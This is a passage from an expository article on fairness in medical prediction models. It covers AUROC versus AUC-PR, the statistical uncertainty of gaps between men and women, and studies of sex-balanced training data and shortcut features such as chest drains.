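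For choosing a model, the important difference is that AUROC weights all false positives equally, while AUC-PR weights each one by 1/Q, where Q is the share of people flagged at that threshold. False positives therefore count more at high scores, where few people are flagged. The weight is 50 at a threshold that flags 2% of people and 2 at one that flags half.

McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a non-event ranked directly above an event, which a model can correct by swapping the two. *Resolving power* (Beam, 2023) gives the resulting gain in AUROC as 1 / (events × non-events) wherever in the list the swap occurs, but the gain in AUC-PR depends on the position. In the list below, two of the four men and one of the four women have the event.

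| Rank | Person | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | No |
| 2 | Man | Yes |
| 3 | Man | Yes |
| 4 | Woman | No |
| 5 | Man | No |
| 6 | Woman | No |
| 7 | Woman | Yes |
| 8 | Woman | No |

The list has two mistakes, one between the men in places 1 and 2 and one between the women in places 6 and 7. Correcting either raises AUROC from 0.60 to 0.67. Correcting the men's order raises average precision from 0.53 to 0.70, while correcting the women's order raises it only to 0.56, so the gain is seven times as large for the men's. A developer who could correct only one mistake, and judged by AUC-PR, would correct the men's order.

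McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that correcting the higher of two mistakes always raises AUC-PR more. This is not always true on a finite list. Correcting a mistake raises AUC-PR by the precision at the event before the swap, divided by the event's new rank and by the number of events. Precision usually falls further down the list, so correcting a higher mistake usually gains more. But if the only events are in 11th and 13th place, correcting the lower mistake gains more.

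Mistakes near the top of the ranking tend to involve the group with more events because that group has more of the high scores. In the invented dataset, women are 30% of the records, but the classifier that inferred sex flagged 735 men and 96 women at a threshold of 30%. Two adjacent records near the top of its ranking are therefore likely to both be men.

### What happens as the base rates move apart

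McDermott and colleagues' third theorem formalizes this for two groups, assuming that the low-rate group's scores are perfectly calibrated. It concerns the mistake whose correction would raise AUC-PR the most. As the low-rate group's base rate approaches zero while the other group stays the same, the probability that this mistake lies entirely within the high-rate group approaches 1.

Calibration limits how many people can have high scores. At least half of the women with a calibrated score of 50% or more must have the event, so if 4% of women have it, at most 8% can score that high. If 0.4% have it, the limit is 0.8%. As the base rate falls, fewer women can appear near the top of the ranking, where correcting errors raises the overall AUC-PR most.

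The theorem describes a limit, so it does not show how strong the effect is at base rates of 4% and 10%. McDermott and colleagues also acknowledge that perfect calibration is a restrictive assumption and that the theorem does not account for differences in how hard the task is for each group.

They therefore simulated two groups of equal size with base rates of 5% and 1% and a starting AUROC of about 0.85. In one test, each group had 200 people, and the program corrected one mistake at a time for 50 steps. To raise AUROC, it picked a mistake at random, since correcting any mistake raises AUROC by the same amount. To raise AUC-PR, it picked the highest-scoring mistake. In a second test, with 100 people per group, the program randomly shifted everyone's rank by up to three places, tried several such shuffles, and kept the one with the best overall score on the metric being optimized. It repeated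 this 25 times.

When the program selected models by AUROC, both groups improved about equally. When it selected by AUC-PR, the high-rate group improved more in both tests, and the low-rate group's AUROC fell in the second. The second test is more informative, because the first always corrected the top mistake for AUC-PR, which built in part of the difference. The simulations are also very small, so a base rate of 1% gives only one or two events in the low-rate group. McDermott and colleagues averaged over 20 random datasets, but a real validation set would rarely be so extreme.

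### Tests on real data

McDermott and colleagues then tested four public datasets, each split by sex and by race. They discarded records from the larger group until the two groups were equal in size, but the groups still differed in base rate.

| Outcome to predict | Base rates by sex | Ratio | Base rates by race | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 30.1%, 10.7% | 2.81 | 24.6%, 12.2% | 2.02 |
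| Reoffending within two years | 52.0%, 39.4% | 1.32 | 55.4%, 42.3% | 1.31 |
| Passing the bar exam | 96.0%, 95.0% | 1.01 | 96.5%, 77.2% | 1.25 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care admission | 12.5%, 11.9% | 1.05 | 13.9%, 9.3% | 1.49 |

For each comparison, they trained many models with XGBoost, a method that combines decision trees. They varied the weight on the high-rate group so that only some of the models worked better for it. They then calculated the correlation between a model's overall validation score and its AUROC gap on the test set, which is the high-rate group's AUROC minus the low-rate group's. If selecting by AUC-PR tends to widen gaps, this correlation should be more positive when the validation score is AUC-PR than when it is AUROC.

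The results were mixed when base rates were close, but the correlation was more positive for AUC-PR when base rates were further apart, as predicted. Across the eight comparisons, the difference between the two correlations rose with the ratio of base rates (rank correlation 0.905, p = 0.002).

The evidence supports a real but mild effect. The eight comparisons are not independent because they come from only four datasets, and the trend depends heavily on the income data, which has the two largest ratios. A difference between correlations also does not measure how much a gap widens when a developer switches from AUROC to AUC-PR. The invented dataset has a ratio of 2.5, which is within the range of the income data and well below the ratio of 5 in the simulations.

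### When only the highest scores matter

The extra weight on the top of the ranking is useful if people will act only on the top-ranked cases. *Is the new model better?* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared two models that predict acute ovarian failure in survivors of childhood cancer. One used the radiation dose prescribed to the abdomen and pelvis, and the other used an estimate of the dose that reached the ovaries, which is more expensive to obtain. The test group had 875 survivors, 50 of whom had ovarian failure.

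The model based on the ovarian dose had a slightly lower AUROC than the other model (0.94 compared with 0.96) but a much higher average precision (0.68 compared with 0.46). It gave 37 people a risk of at least 50%, and 30 of them had ovarian failure. The other model gave 13 people a risk that high, and six of them had ovarian failure. The ovarian-dose model was clearly better for a doctor who wants to find the patients at highest risk, despite its lower AUROC.

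Zhou and colleagues and McDermott and colleagues both find that AUROC weights all parts of the ranking equally and AUC-PR gives more weight to the top, but their advice on screening differs. Zhou and colleagues recommend AUC-PR for finding a high-risk group, for example when screening for a rare outcome. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for early cancer screening because missing a case does serious harm, so the programme will set a low threshold and the mistakes that matter will be far down the list. A programme that can follow up only a few people needs the ranking to be accurate at the top, while one that must miss almost nobody needs it to be accurate further down.

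McDermott and colleagues still recommend AUC-PR when false alarms are costly and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when chemists choose a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They advise against it when an organisation must share a scarce resource fairly among groups. The top of the list matters in that case, but ranking everyone together can leave the low-rate group with little of the resource.

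Others make a broader case for AUC-PR. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that readers who see only the ROC curve can overlook how low precision is when events are rare. Mihelich and colleagues (2024), in *Interplay of ROC and Precision-Recall AUCs*, derive limits on a model's possible AUC-PR for a given AUROC, and conclude that AUC-PR should take priority in some imbalanced datasets.

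Saito and Rehmsmeier limit their argument to evaluating finished models and explicitly exclude selecting models during training. Later papers often overlook such limits. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that called AUC-PR better than AUROC for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting rare cases, still cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the view that AUC-PR is more informative when events are rare.

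### AUROC as a guide to the better AUC-PR

A developer who wants a high AUC-PR may still do better to select models by AUROC, because AUC-PR varies more from sample to sample. Beam simulated datasets of 10,000 records and compared how well each measure distinguished models of similar quality. AUROC did better at every base rate for models with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.85. AUC-PR did better only for excellent models, with an AUROC of 0.95, at base rates of 20% or less.

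Beam then tested this on 69,973 hospital records of people with diabetes, 9% of whom were readmitted within 30 days. Each of 500 trials compared six XGBoost models, and Beam analysed 499 of the trials. The two measures picked different models in 218 trials. In 134 of these (61%), the model with the highest validation AUROC also had the higher AUC-PR on the test data. The average advantage was only 0.0017, and all the models were weak, with an AUROC of about 0.62. The experiment did not examine subgroups, but it shows that choosing a model by AUROC does not necessarily mean a lower AUC-PR.

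The choice between AUC-PR and AUROC matters only for imperfect models. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that ranking people by the likelihood ratio, which puts them in order of their true risk, gives the lowest possible false positive rate at every sensitivity. That ranking therefore has the highest possible AUC-PR and AUROC. Two models can rank differently on the two measures only if their ROC curves cross, meaning that each model is better in a different part of the ranking.

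Van Calster and colleagues consider neither measure enough for a clinical decision. They recommend reporting AUROC but say that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful. They advise against AUC-PR because it mixes separation with usefulness and ignores the people whom a model correctly leaves unflagged. To judge usefulness they recommend net benefit, calculated at the threshold t that doctors will actually use:

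net benefit = (events flagged − false alarms × t / (1 − t)) / all records

At a threshold of 10%, the weight t / (1 − t) is one ninth, the same trade-off as in the ovarian tumour example.

### Two models for the invented dataset

Suppose a developer has to choose between two models for the 10,000 records. Model A is the classifier from the previous section, with the same ROC curve for men and women. Model B finds more men than Model A at the strictest threshold and fewer women at the middle one. At each of the three thresholds, the false positive rate is the same for both models and both sexes.

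| False positive rate | Sensitivity of A, both sexes | Sensitivity of B, men | Sensitivity of B, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 5% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The next table gives the two areas for each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC-PR, everyone | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| AUROC, everyone | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| AUROC, men | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| AUROC, women | 0.88 | 0.83 |

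A developer who selects by overall AUC-PR would choose B, and so create a gap that A does not have. Whether B is the better model depends on its use. If a clinic can examine only 300 people, B would find about 241 events, about 25 of them among women, and A would find about 204, about 30 of them among women. If the clinic instead flags everyone with a risk of at least 10%, which corresponds to the middle threshold, B is worse. It raises the same 459 false alarms as A but finds 468 events instead of 492, and the 24 extra missed events are all among women. Net benefit is 0.044 for A and 0.042 for B.

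Overall AUROC is higher for A in this example, but it does not reliably protect women either, because most of the pairs it compares are pairs of men. McDermott and colleagues reduced this problem by making their groups equal in size. In the invented dataset, a rise of 0.01 in men's AUROC would outweigh a fall of 0.12 in women's if the ranking within each man-woman pair did not change. Overall net benefit has a similar weakness, because it would be higher for a model that found 30 more men and 24 fewer women with the same number of false alarms.

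The developer should therefore calculate AUROC, and net benefit at the threshold the clinic will use, separately for men and women, and decide before seeing the results how large a loss for either sex is acceptable. This requires enough women with the event in the validation set. A validation set made up of a fifth of the records will have about 24 such women, so each one the model misses will lower women's sensitivity by about four percentage points.

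## How much of a measured gap is chance

Chance alone usually produces some gap between men and women on a test set, and the smaller group's result varies more. If a developer holds back a fifth of the invented dataset for testing, the test set has about 140 men and 24 women with the event.

Suppose the true sensitivity is 60% for both sexes. The standard error of a measured share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of cases. For sensitivity, n counts only events, so the standard error is 4.1 percentage points for men and 10 for women. The standard error of the gap is √(4.1² + 10²) = 10.8 points. The average size of a purely random gap, ignoring direction, is about 0.8 times its standard error, so chance alone would produce an average gap of about 9 points.

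In a test at the usual 5% level, only gaps above about 21 points would be significant, and the true gap would have to be about 30 points for the test to detect it four times out of five. The false positive rate can be compared much more precisely. With 1,260 men and 576 women without the event, its standard error at a true rate of 5% is 0.6 points for men and 0.9 for women.

Snell, Archer and colleagues, in *Simulation-based sample size calculations for studies externally validating a prediction model*, mention a rule of thumb that a test set needs at least 100, or even 200, events. They recommend simulating the planned study instead, to see how precise its results would be. At a 4% base rate, a test set would need 2,500 women to include 100 with the event. The invented dataset has only 120 women with the event, so putting 100 of them in the test set would leave 20 for training.

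For some measures, precision depends on more than the number of events. With the number of events held equal, the simulations in *External validation of clinical prediction models* gave more precise estimates of AUROC for rare events than for common ones, probably because the samples with rare events contained more non-events.

Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, call this a "resolution limit". They studied how often a classifier gives each group an unfavourable decision. If 90% of the population receives one, a group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable decisions, for the difference to be significant. Sensitivity has the same limit. If a classifier misses 40% of events in men and the test set has only three women with the event, it would miss all three 6% of the time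 even if it worked equally well for women, so no result could show at the 5% level that it works worse for them.

### Why measured gaps are too large on average

A gap calculated as the men's value minus the women's is right on average, because chance moves it equally in both directions. But many audits report only the size of the gap, so a chance difference in either direction counts as a disparity. In the example, the average measured size is 9 points when the true gap is zero and 12 points when the true gap is 10. This upward bias is small when the true gap is large compared with its standard error.

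Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in every summary of group differences they examined, including the difference between the best and worst groups. For the variance between groups, they showed that the excess equals the average of the groups' squared standard errors, so an analyst can subtract it. With two groups, this means subtracting both squared standard errors from the squared gap. In the example, a measured gap of 15 points would shrink to about 10, and one of 9 points to zero.

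The correction can change the conclusion of an audit. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on US census records to predict who earned over $50,000 a year. Its sensitivity appeared to differ between racial groups and between age groups under the uncorrected intervals, but the corrected intervals included zero. Some groups were tiny, and the oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test set. An auditor who compares the gap between the sexes with the gap across many small age groups could therefore wrongly conclude that age matters more.

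### Resampling people and shuffling labels

The bootstrap, the resampling method Lotfinia and colleagues used in their test of 117 chest X-ray models, can also give an interval for a gap. The analyst recalculates the gap on each of perhaps 1,000 resamples and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

As in that test, the analyst should draw people rather than records. Suppose each of the 24 women had five X-rays and the classifier always scored a woman's five images alike. The 120 images would contain no more information about sensitivity than one image per woman, but a bootstrap that drew images would give a standard error of 4.5 points instead of 10.

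A bootstrap does not remove the upward bias in the size of a gap, because it resamples data that already contain a chance difference and so adds more chance variation. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups with identical true performance, and the ordinary 95% interval for the variance between groups missed the true value of zero in all 1,000 runs. Intervals that corrected for both sources of chance variation included the true value in 93% to 99.7% of runs across four scenarios. An interval for the signed difference, the men's value minus the women's, does not have this bias because positive and negative errors can cancel.

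A permutation test estimates how large a gap would arise if sex made no difference. The analyst shuffles the "male" and "female" labels among the people in the test set, recalculates the gap, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the measured one.

*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) shows that this simple version fails when base rates differ. In its simulations, two groups of 200 people had event rates of 80% and 20%, and the classifier caught 90% of events in both. The test should have reported a significant difference in 5% of simulations but did so in 12%. Shuffling gives each group about 100 events instead of 160 and 40, so the shuffled gaps vary less than real ones. The same calculation for the invented test set gives a false alarm rate of about 13%.

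Dividing every gap, real or shuffled, by its own standard error, which statisticians call studentizing, reduced the permutation test's false alarm rate to 4.9%. A basic bootstrap had a rate of 10.8%, so DiCiccio and colleagues prefer the studentized permutation test. Another option is to shuffle the sex labels separately among events and non-events, which keeps the number of events in the women's group at 24. But this assumes that events look the same in both sexes, a stronger condition than equal sensitivity.

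An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the classifier has no gaps. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. In the invented test set, correcting for 20 tests would raise the gap required for significance from 21 points to about 33.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, flag groups using a less strict rule that limits the expected share of false flags. They audited COMPAS on 58 groups defined by race, gender and age, set this limit at 10%, and flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average. To certify that a classifier works acceptably for a group, they use bounds that hold for all groups at once, because they consider a false assurance worse than a false flag.

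### Average precision with few events

AUC-PR is especially unstable when events are few, because the top of the ranking strongly affects it. Suppose the four highest-scoring women all have the event. Ranking one woman without the event above them would lower the precision at those four from 1 to 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. These four drops alone would lower the women's average precision by about 0.05 with 24 events and about 0.01 with 140.

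Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, compared methods of estimating AUC-PR on simulated data with known answers. With ten events, most methods overestimated AUC-PR on average. One of the confidence intervals they recommend is calculated on the log-odds of the AUC-PR, with a standard error of 1/√(n × AUC-PR × (1 − AUC-PR)), where n is the number of events. For the average precisions in the earlier example, the interval is 0.14 to 0.50 for women and 0.38 to 0.54 for men. The women's interval includes the men's estimate of 0.46, even though the difference in base rates creates a real gap in average precision.

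Researchers with a small test set often repeat the random split into training and test data and report the average. This reduces the influence of any one split, but it adds no new people to the data. If 20 splits were independent, averaging them would reduce the standard error of women's sensitivity from 10 points to 2.2. However, every split draws on the same 120 women with the event, and even a test on all 120 would have a standard error of 4.5 points.

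Cross-validation tests each record once, so it uses all 120 women. But like repeated splitting, it evaluates several models trained on different records, not the single model that a clinic will use. Boyd, Eng and Page also advise against calculating an interval for AUC-PR from the variation between the parts of a ten-part cross-validation.

### The meval toolbox

*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, December 2025) is a free Python toolbox for medical imaging that combines several of these methods. It takes a model's predictions, the true outcomes and information about the patients, and produces a report on each subgroup.

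Sutariya and Petersen advise against comparing AUC-PR or F1 between groups with different base rates. They also advise against expected calibration error, a common measure of how far scores differ from observed frequencies, because it changes with sample size even when calibration does not. The toolbox offers AUROC, sensitivity, specificity (the share of non-events that the classifier does not flag) and a calibration measure that corrects for sample size.

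It also offers the area under Flach and Kull's precision-recall-gain curve as an alternative to AUC-PR. This area still depends slightly on the base rate and can be undefined for small groups. The curve starts where sensitivity equals the base rate, which is 4% for women, but a classifier that detects just one of 24 events already has a sensitivity of 4.2%. If the highest-scoring woman has the event, the curve has no starting point. To avoid this, Sutariya and Petersen calculate only part of the area.

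The toolbox normally calculates AUROC intervals with DeLong's standard formula, but switches to Newcombe's method for groups of 50 or fewer, where DeLong's intervals are often wrong. If a measure needs a bootstrap and the sample is small, the toolbox draws events and non-events separately, so that few resamples lack one or the other. It tests for differences with DiCiccio and colleagues' studentized permutation test and applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With 20 p-values, the correction compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on until one exceeds its threshold.

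To limit the number of tests, the toolbox compares each subgroup with a complementary group instead of with every other subgroup. For sex alone, it compares women with men. It compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over, so a difference could be due to age, sex or both.

In a skin cancer classifier, accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, but the differences mostly followed base rates, and no AUROC difference was significant. A chest X-ray classifier differed between racial groups in specificity but not in AUROC. Its test set had only about 35 positive images per label for each racial group, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference in AUROC.

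### A men's AUROC based on one man

*Human-Centered Multi-Sensor Framework for Identifying Driving Patterns Associated with Cognitive Decline* (Moshfeghi, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of a small group. The researchers recorded 20,145 car trips by 51 older drivers in Florida and trained a logistic regression to recognise mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline in thinking that falls short of dementia. The inputs included driving behaviour, age and gender. Ten drivers had the impairment, nine of them women. The researchers tested the model by training it on 50 drivers, scoring the remaining one, and repeating this for every driver.

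| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 23 | 28 |
| Drivers with impairment | 9 | 1 |
| Flagged, with impairment | 8 of 9 | 0 of 1 |
| Flagged, without impairment | 12 of 14 | 2 of 27 |
| AUROC | 0.429 | 0.000 |

An AUROC of 0.000 for men means only that the one man with impairment scored lower than the other 27. If the scores had nothing to do with impairment, he would have had a 1 in 28 chance of scoring lowest and the same chance of scoring highest, which would have given an AUROC of 1. For sensitivity, the 95% Wilson interval, which suits small counts, runs from 0% to 79%.

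A bootstrap would make this result look certain. Every resample that included the man would give an AUROC of 0, so the interval would run from 0 to 0. About 36% of ordinary resamples would leave him out, so their AUROC would be undefined.

The test design may also have lowered his score. When the researchers held him out, the nine remaining people with impairment were all women, so the model could learn from the training data that men never had it. The models that scored the other 27 men had his record in their training data. When Moshfeghi and colleagues used only driving data, men's AUROC rose to 0.667, so he now outranked 18 of the 27, but the model still classified him as unimpaired.

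The study shows a large gap in false alarms. The model flagged 86% of the women without impairment and 7% of the men without it, a difference of about seven standard errors. The study gives little evidence that the model recognises impairment within either sex, since the women's AUROC is about half a standard error below chance. The overall AUROC was 0.698, lower than the 0.78 that ranking every woman above every man would give in this sample.

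An earlier version of the analysis reported an AUROC of 0.972. Moshfeghi and colleagues attribute that figure to treating trips as independent cases and to leakage between training and test data. Their corrected analysis uses one record per person.

### Steps for auditing a gap

Suppose the classifier detects 84 of the 140 men's events in the test set and 11 of the 24 women's. Its sensitivity is then 60% for men and 46% for women, a gap of 14 percentage points.

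1. **Count the events for each sex.** The test set has 2,000 people, but the comparison of sensitivity rests on 164 of them, and mostly on the 24 women. If either sex has only a handful of events, the auditor should report the counts and leave the gap unresolved.

2. **Calculate intervals.** *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for sensitivity and 1,000 bootstrap resamples for AUROC. Here the Wilson interval for sensitivity is 52% to 68% for men and 28% to 65% for women. The gap also needs its own interval, which runs from about −7 to 36 points.

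3. **Compare the gap with what chance would produce.** A random gap would be about 9 points on average, and one of at least 14 points would occur about one time in five. The data are therefore compatible with no gap, but also with a very large one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes reporting the distance between zero and the nearest end of the interval, and counting it as zero when the interval includes zero. In this audit the score would be zero, which, as the paper acknowledges, does not rule out a real disparity in a small group.

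4. **Look for other differences between the men and women.** Age, hospital and severity of disease can all create a gap. Suppose the classifier catches 70% of events at one hospital and 50% at another, regardless of sex. If 100 of the 140 men but only six of the 24 women came from the first hospital, the expected sensitivity would be 64% for men and 55% for women. Calculating the gap within each hospital would reveal this, although with only six women at one of them, the separate results would be even less precise. A gap explained by hospital still means that the classifier misses a larger share of women's events, but the developer should then look for the cause at the second hospital.

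## Equal numbers of men and women, and separate models

When an audit finds a gap that is probably real, an obvious remedy is to train on equal numbers of men and women. This worked for the chest X-rays that Larrazabal and colleagues studied, where the base rates were also equal. In a dataset like the invented one, balancing the number of men and women does not balance the number of events, so the developer must first choose which to balance.

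### What "balanced" can mean

The developer could draw 3,000 of the 7,000 men at random. The training set would then have as many women as men, but about 300 events among men and 120 among women. The base rates would still be 10% for men and 4% for women, so a classifier that can infer sex would still give men higher scores for the same evidence.

To match the events as well, the developer would keep 120 men with the event and 2,880 without it. This removes the difference in base rates but cuts the total number of events from 820 to 240. Some developers also want as many events as non-events, which leaves 480 records.

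The table shows the resulting loss of precision. It assumes that a measurement differs between events and non-events by the same amount in both sexes, so the classifier can estimate that difference from everyone's data. The last column gives the standard error of the estimate, in standard deviations of the measurement.

| Training set | Men's events | Women's events | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
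| Original | 700 of 7,000 | 120 of 3,000 | 0.037 |
| Equal numbers of people | 300 of 3,000 | 120 of 3,000 | 0.051 |
| Equal numbers of people and events | 120 of 3,000 | 120 of 3,000 | 0.066 |
| Equal numbers of events and non-events too | 120 of 240 | 120 of 240 | 0.091 |

Removing men from the training data adds no information about women, so it helps women mainly when the classifier has to compromise between the sexes. In the earlier example with one adjustable number, training on equal numbers of men and women would move the compromise from 1.3 to 1.5. The extra loss would be 0.25 for each sex, about half what it was for women and nearly three times what it was for men.

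Matching the base rates also makes the scores inaccurate as probabilities. In the earlier example, a man with a measurement of 2 has a 45% chance of the event, but a classifier trained on the matched set would give him a score of 24%, the same as a woman with that measurement. The developer would have to add 0.98 to men's log-odds before anyone used the scores as probabilities.

If unequal base rates are the only concern, dropping 1,800 women without the event discards much less data. This approach, used in the earlier correction of AUC-PR, keeps all 820 events and leaves the standard error at 0.037, although women then make up only 15% of the records. Weighting the records can achieve any of these balances without discarding data.

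### Skin lesions at seven sex ratios

The effect of group size is easiest to see when everything else stays fixed. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, designed such a comparison for a network that distinguishes malignant from benign skin lesions. From 35,884 images in a public archive, they built seven training sets in which images of women made up 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% or 100% of the total. Each set had about 3,500 images, half of them malignant, with equal numbers of patients above and below the age of 60 for each sex. The test set had 1,264 images, half from each sex, and the team repeated the experiment with five random draws.

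The ordinary network did better for men when men supplied at least 75% of the images. It did equally well for both sexes when women supplied 50%, 75% or 95%, and better for women only when the training set had no men. About 180 images of men were therefore enough for the network to do as well for men as for women, but the same number of images of women did not prevent a gap. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that the network picks up cues specific to men too readily, but they did not test this. They also ran no significance tests, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

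The team tried two modified networks. The "reinforcing" network predicted the patient's sex as well as the diagnosis, because features that serve two tasks may generalise better. The "adversarial" network also had an output for sex, but training adjusted the shared layers to make that prediction fail, which should remove information about sex from those layers.

Neither network removed men's advantage when most of the training images came from men. The reinforcing network had no gap with balanced or mostly female data, but the ordinary network also had little or no gap with that data. The adversarial network closed the gap only when nearly all the images came from women, and otherwise often favoured men.

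The reinforcing network seems to have failed because it had too few examples of women to learn how the sexes differ. After training on 5% women, it classified almost every woman as a man, so the extra task of predicting sex could not help. This kind of remedy may therefore fail on the most imbalanced datasets, which need it most.

All the networks did worse overall on two outside collections, one of them smartphone photographs from Brazil, and the gaps between men and women were smaller. Raumanns and colleagues also cite a study of a commercial skin cancer classifier that showed no significant sex gap, although its training set of over 150,000 images was mostly male. An unequal ratio may matter less when even the smaller group has tens of thousands of images.

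### Chest X-rays and the drains in them

The results for chest X-rays were less clear. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, trained networks on the NIH and CheXpert collections with 0%, 50% or 100% women. They used one image per patient, tested on equal numbers of men and women, and repeated the experiment on ten random splits. They let base rates differ between the sexes, so their balanced sets had equal numbers of men and women but unequal numbers of positive cases.

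For most combinations of disease and dataset, networks trained on only one sex were not consistently more accurate for that sex than for the other, as they would be if group size caused the gaps. In the NIH images, for example, the networks detected a collapsed lung better in men even when they had trained only on women. In CheXpert, they detected it better in women.

Weng and colleagues tested whether breast tissue obscuring the lungs explained the gap. They cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, which slightly lowered performance for both sexes but did not close the gap. The reversal between the two collections is also evidence against a purely biological cause. Large gaps in detecting a collapsed lung appeared only when the team tested on NIH images, whichever collection they had used for training, so the cause was probably in the test images.

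*Slicing Through Bias*, a follow-up by Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), found a likely cause. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. Olesen and colleagues grouped images that the network represented similarly, then looked at what the images within the best and worst groups had in common. The network gave higher scores to images with a drain, whether or not the lung had collapsed. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, a 2022 case study of the same problem, had reported an AUROC of 0.85 for images with drains and 0.77 for those without.

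The share of patients with a drain differed between men and women.

| Patients | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, collapsed lung | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, collapsed lung | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no collapsed lung | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These figures fit the reversal. In the NIH images, drains raised the scores of more men who had the condition, which made men's cases easier to detect. In CheXpert, they raised the scores of more men who did not have it, which made men's cases harder to distinguish.

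Olesen and colleagues then tested their network on a CheXpert sample in which men and women had drains equally often. The gap in AUROC, which had been significant (p < 0.001), no longer was (p > 0.1). This is good evidence that drains caused much of the gap, though it does not prove that the gap vanished, because the comparison rests on ten splits of the same data and some of the drain labels came from non-experts. Balancing the number of men and women had not changed how often each group had drains.

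The same method suggested a second shortcut for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Among images without the condition, 95% of a sample from the worst group showed heart-monitor cables, compared with 10% from the best group. The team did not test whether the cables explain the sex gap for atelectasis.

### Balancing with synthetic records

Researchers with small datasets often add records of women instead of discarding records of men. SMOTE, a common tool, creates a synthetic record by choosing a point between two similar real ones. Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, used it on 583 patient records from India, 416 of them from people with liver disease. They trained four types of classifier on the original mix of 441 men and 142 women and on a balanced version, and repeated each experiment 100 times.

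The table gives men's sensitivity minus women's, in percentage points. A positive number means that the classifier missed a larger share of women's cases.

| Classifier | Original mix | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 21.0 | 12.9 |
| Logistic regression | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Naive Bayes | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Support vector machine | 2.6 | −4.6 |

The gap shrank for the random forest, reversed for the support vector machine, and stayed the same or grew for the other two models. However, this was a poor test of balancing the sexes, because the synthetic records also changed the base rates of liver disease. In the original data, 65% of the women and 73% of the men had the disease, compared with 31% and 54% in the balanced data, because most of the synthetic women were healthy. The odds of disease for men rose from 1.5 to 2.6 times those for women.

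A classifier that learned this would miss more cases and raise fewer false alarms among women. Equalising the numbers of men and women had made the other imbalance worse, and the gap in false positive rates did widen for all four classifiers, for example from 7 to 12 points for the random forest.

Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, ran a larger version of the experiment on two heart datasets. One recorded deaths among 299 people with heart failure, and the other recorded coronary artery disease. For each dataset, they trained random forests on the original mix, a set balanced with SMOTE, women only and men only. They tried each of these with four choices of input variables, for 16 experiments per dataset.

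In the heart-failure data, the classifier missed a significantly larger share of women's events in 13 of the 16 experiments. The next table gives the share of events missed when the classifier used all the variables.

| Training set | Heart failure, women | Heart failure, men | Coronary disease, women | Coronary disease, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 36% | 28% | 25% | 13% |
| Balanced | 85% | 67% | 5% | 12% |
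| Women only | 74% | 67% | 4% | 23% |
| Men only | 79% | 65% | 22% | 12% |

In the heart-failure data, 32% of both the men and the women died, so base rates do not explain the original gap. The results after balancing look doubtful because the share of missed deaths more than doubled, even though the balanced training set was larger than the original (272 records compared with 209).

The reported results for women also do not fit the real patients. If 32% of the women in the test set had died and the classifier had missed 85% of those deaths, its accuracy for women could be at most about 72%, but Straw and colleagues report 78%. The test set therefore probably included synthetic women, most of them survivors. If so, balancing lowered women's base rate here too, and the 13 experiments are weaker evidence than they appear that gaps persist after balancing.

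The coronary results have a related problem. Balanced training reversed the gap and cut the share of women's cases that were missed from 25% to 5%. If synthetic women were in this test set as well, some of them lay between real women in the training set, which would make them easy to classify. The direction of the change is plausible, but the improvement is probably overstated.

Straw and colleagues also tried a boosting method that penalises differences in error rates during training. In the coronary data, it reduced the gap in missed events from 28 to 19 points but lowered accuracy by about 3 points. It made almost no difference in the heart-failure data.

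### Tasks that are harder in one sex

Some gaps persist when a dataset has as many women as men, both with and without the outcome. Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, built such a dataset from brain scans. They grouped people by diagnosis and five-year age range, then dropped people at random until each group had as many women as men. Each sex then had 153 healthy people and 63 with Alzheimer's disease. They trained 50 networks, five on each of ten random splits of the data.

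| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83.8% | 71.1% |
| Specificity | 91.4% | 87.0% |
| AUROC | 0.950 | 0.862 |

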